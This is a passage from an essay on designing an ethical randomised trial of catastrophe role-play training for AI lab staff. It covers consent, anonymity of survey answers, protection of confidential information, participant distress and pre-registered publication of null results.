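A trial in Uganda shows why the six-month survey is necessary. *Adding video-debriefing to Helping-Babies-Breathe training enhanced retention of neonatal resuscitation knowledge* describes health workers who learned to revive newborns, some of whom also had a video debrief. Straight after training, those with the debrief scored an average of 95 on ventilating a baby with a bag and mask, and the others scored 86. A month later the averages were 95 and 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the difference at six months wasn't statistically clear either.

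### Consent, secrets and distress

A lab can require staff to attend a training session, but it shouldn't require them to be research subjects. Hemming and Taljaard stress that randomising groups is not a way to avoid seeking individual consent. In interviews for *Researchers' perceptions of ethical challenges in cluster randomized trials*, even experienced researchers were unsure when they needed consent, from whom, and how much a "gatekeeper" can decide on a group's behalf. An expert group has tried to settle such questions in the *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials*, whose 15 recommendations cover gatekeepers, consent and review by an ethics committee.

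A lab manager could reasonably agree to give up the team's afternoon for the exercise. Each employee should decide privately whether to answer the surveys, and the manager should never find out who declined. Anyone who doesn't want to act out a catastrophe should be able to choose other training without giving a reason.

The employer shouldn't see individual answers either, especially as it has a stake in the result. At Sandoz/Novartis, an outside firm collected the surveys and gave the company only team averages, and only for teams with at least five responses. As a result, Castro and colleagues could include only about half of the teams in their main analysis. This protection may still be too weak for questions about whistleblowing. If all five respondents in a team say they would go to a regulator, the average reveals how each of them answered. The researchers could keep individual answers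 to themselves and give the lab results only for each of the three large groups, which would protect staff better and keep more teams in the analysis.

The reasons participants write down could contain secrets about unreleased models. If the lab's security staff read them first, they might recognise the writers. The survey instructions should therefore tell people not to name projects, and a researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement could remove any secrets that remain. The scenario could use an old incident that everyone in the trial is already allowed to know about.

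Some participants may find the exercise upsetting, particularly if they have dealt with a real incident. Organisers shouldn't assume the debrief will relieve that distress. *A systematic scoping review on the evidence behind debriefing practices*, which concerns the wellbeing of healthcare workers, found claims of both good and bad effects, many of them from case studies, opinion pieces and small samples. The researchers should ask participants about sleep and anxiety a week later, offer a counsellor who doesn't report to the company, and agree in advance what level of distress would stop the trial.

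### Publishing a disappointing result

A company that pays for a trial may prefer not to publish the results if the trial finds no effect. Castro and colleagues listed their trial in a public registry as *Psychological Safety and Engagement in Teams* (2021), so outsiders could have asked about it if no paper had appeared. An AI lab should also register its trial, listing the main measure, and sign a contract that lets the researchers publish whatever they find. The contract could give the lab 30 days to ask the researchers to remove secrets, but no power to block the results.

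If the exercise and briefing groups, with about 300 people each, ended up with the same average, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them would run from about −0.21 to +0.21 standard deviations. That leaves room for a small effect in either direction but makes a moderate one unlikely. Other labs would want to know this before spending thousands of hours on role-play. If the briefing group had also moved well ahead of the waiting-list group, those labs could hold a lecture by one good speaker instead.
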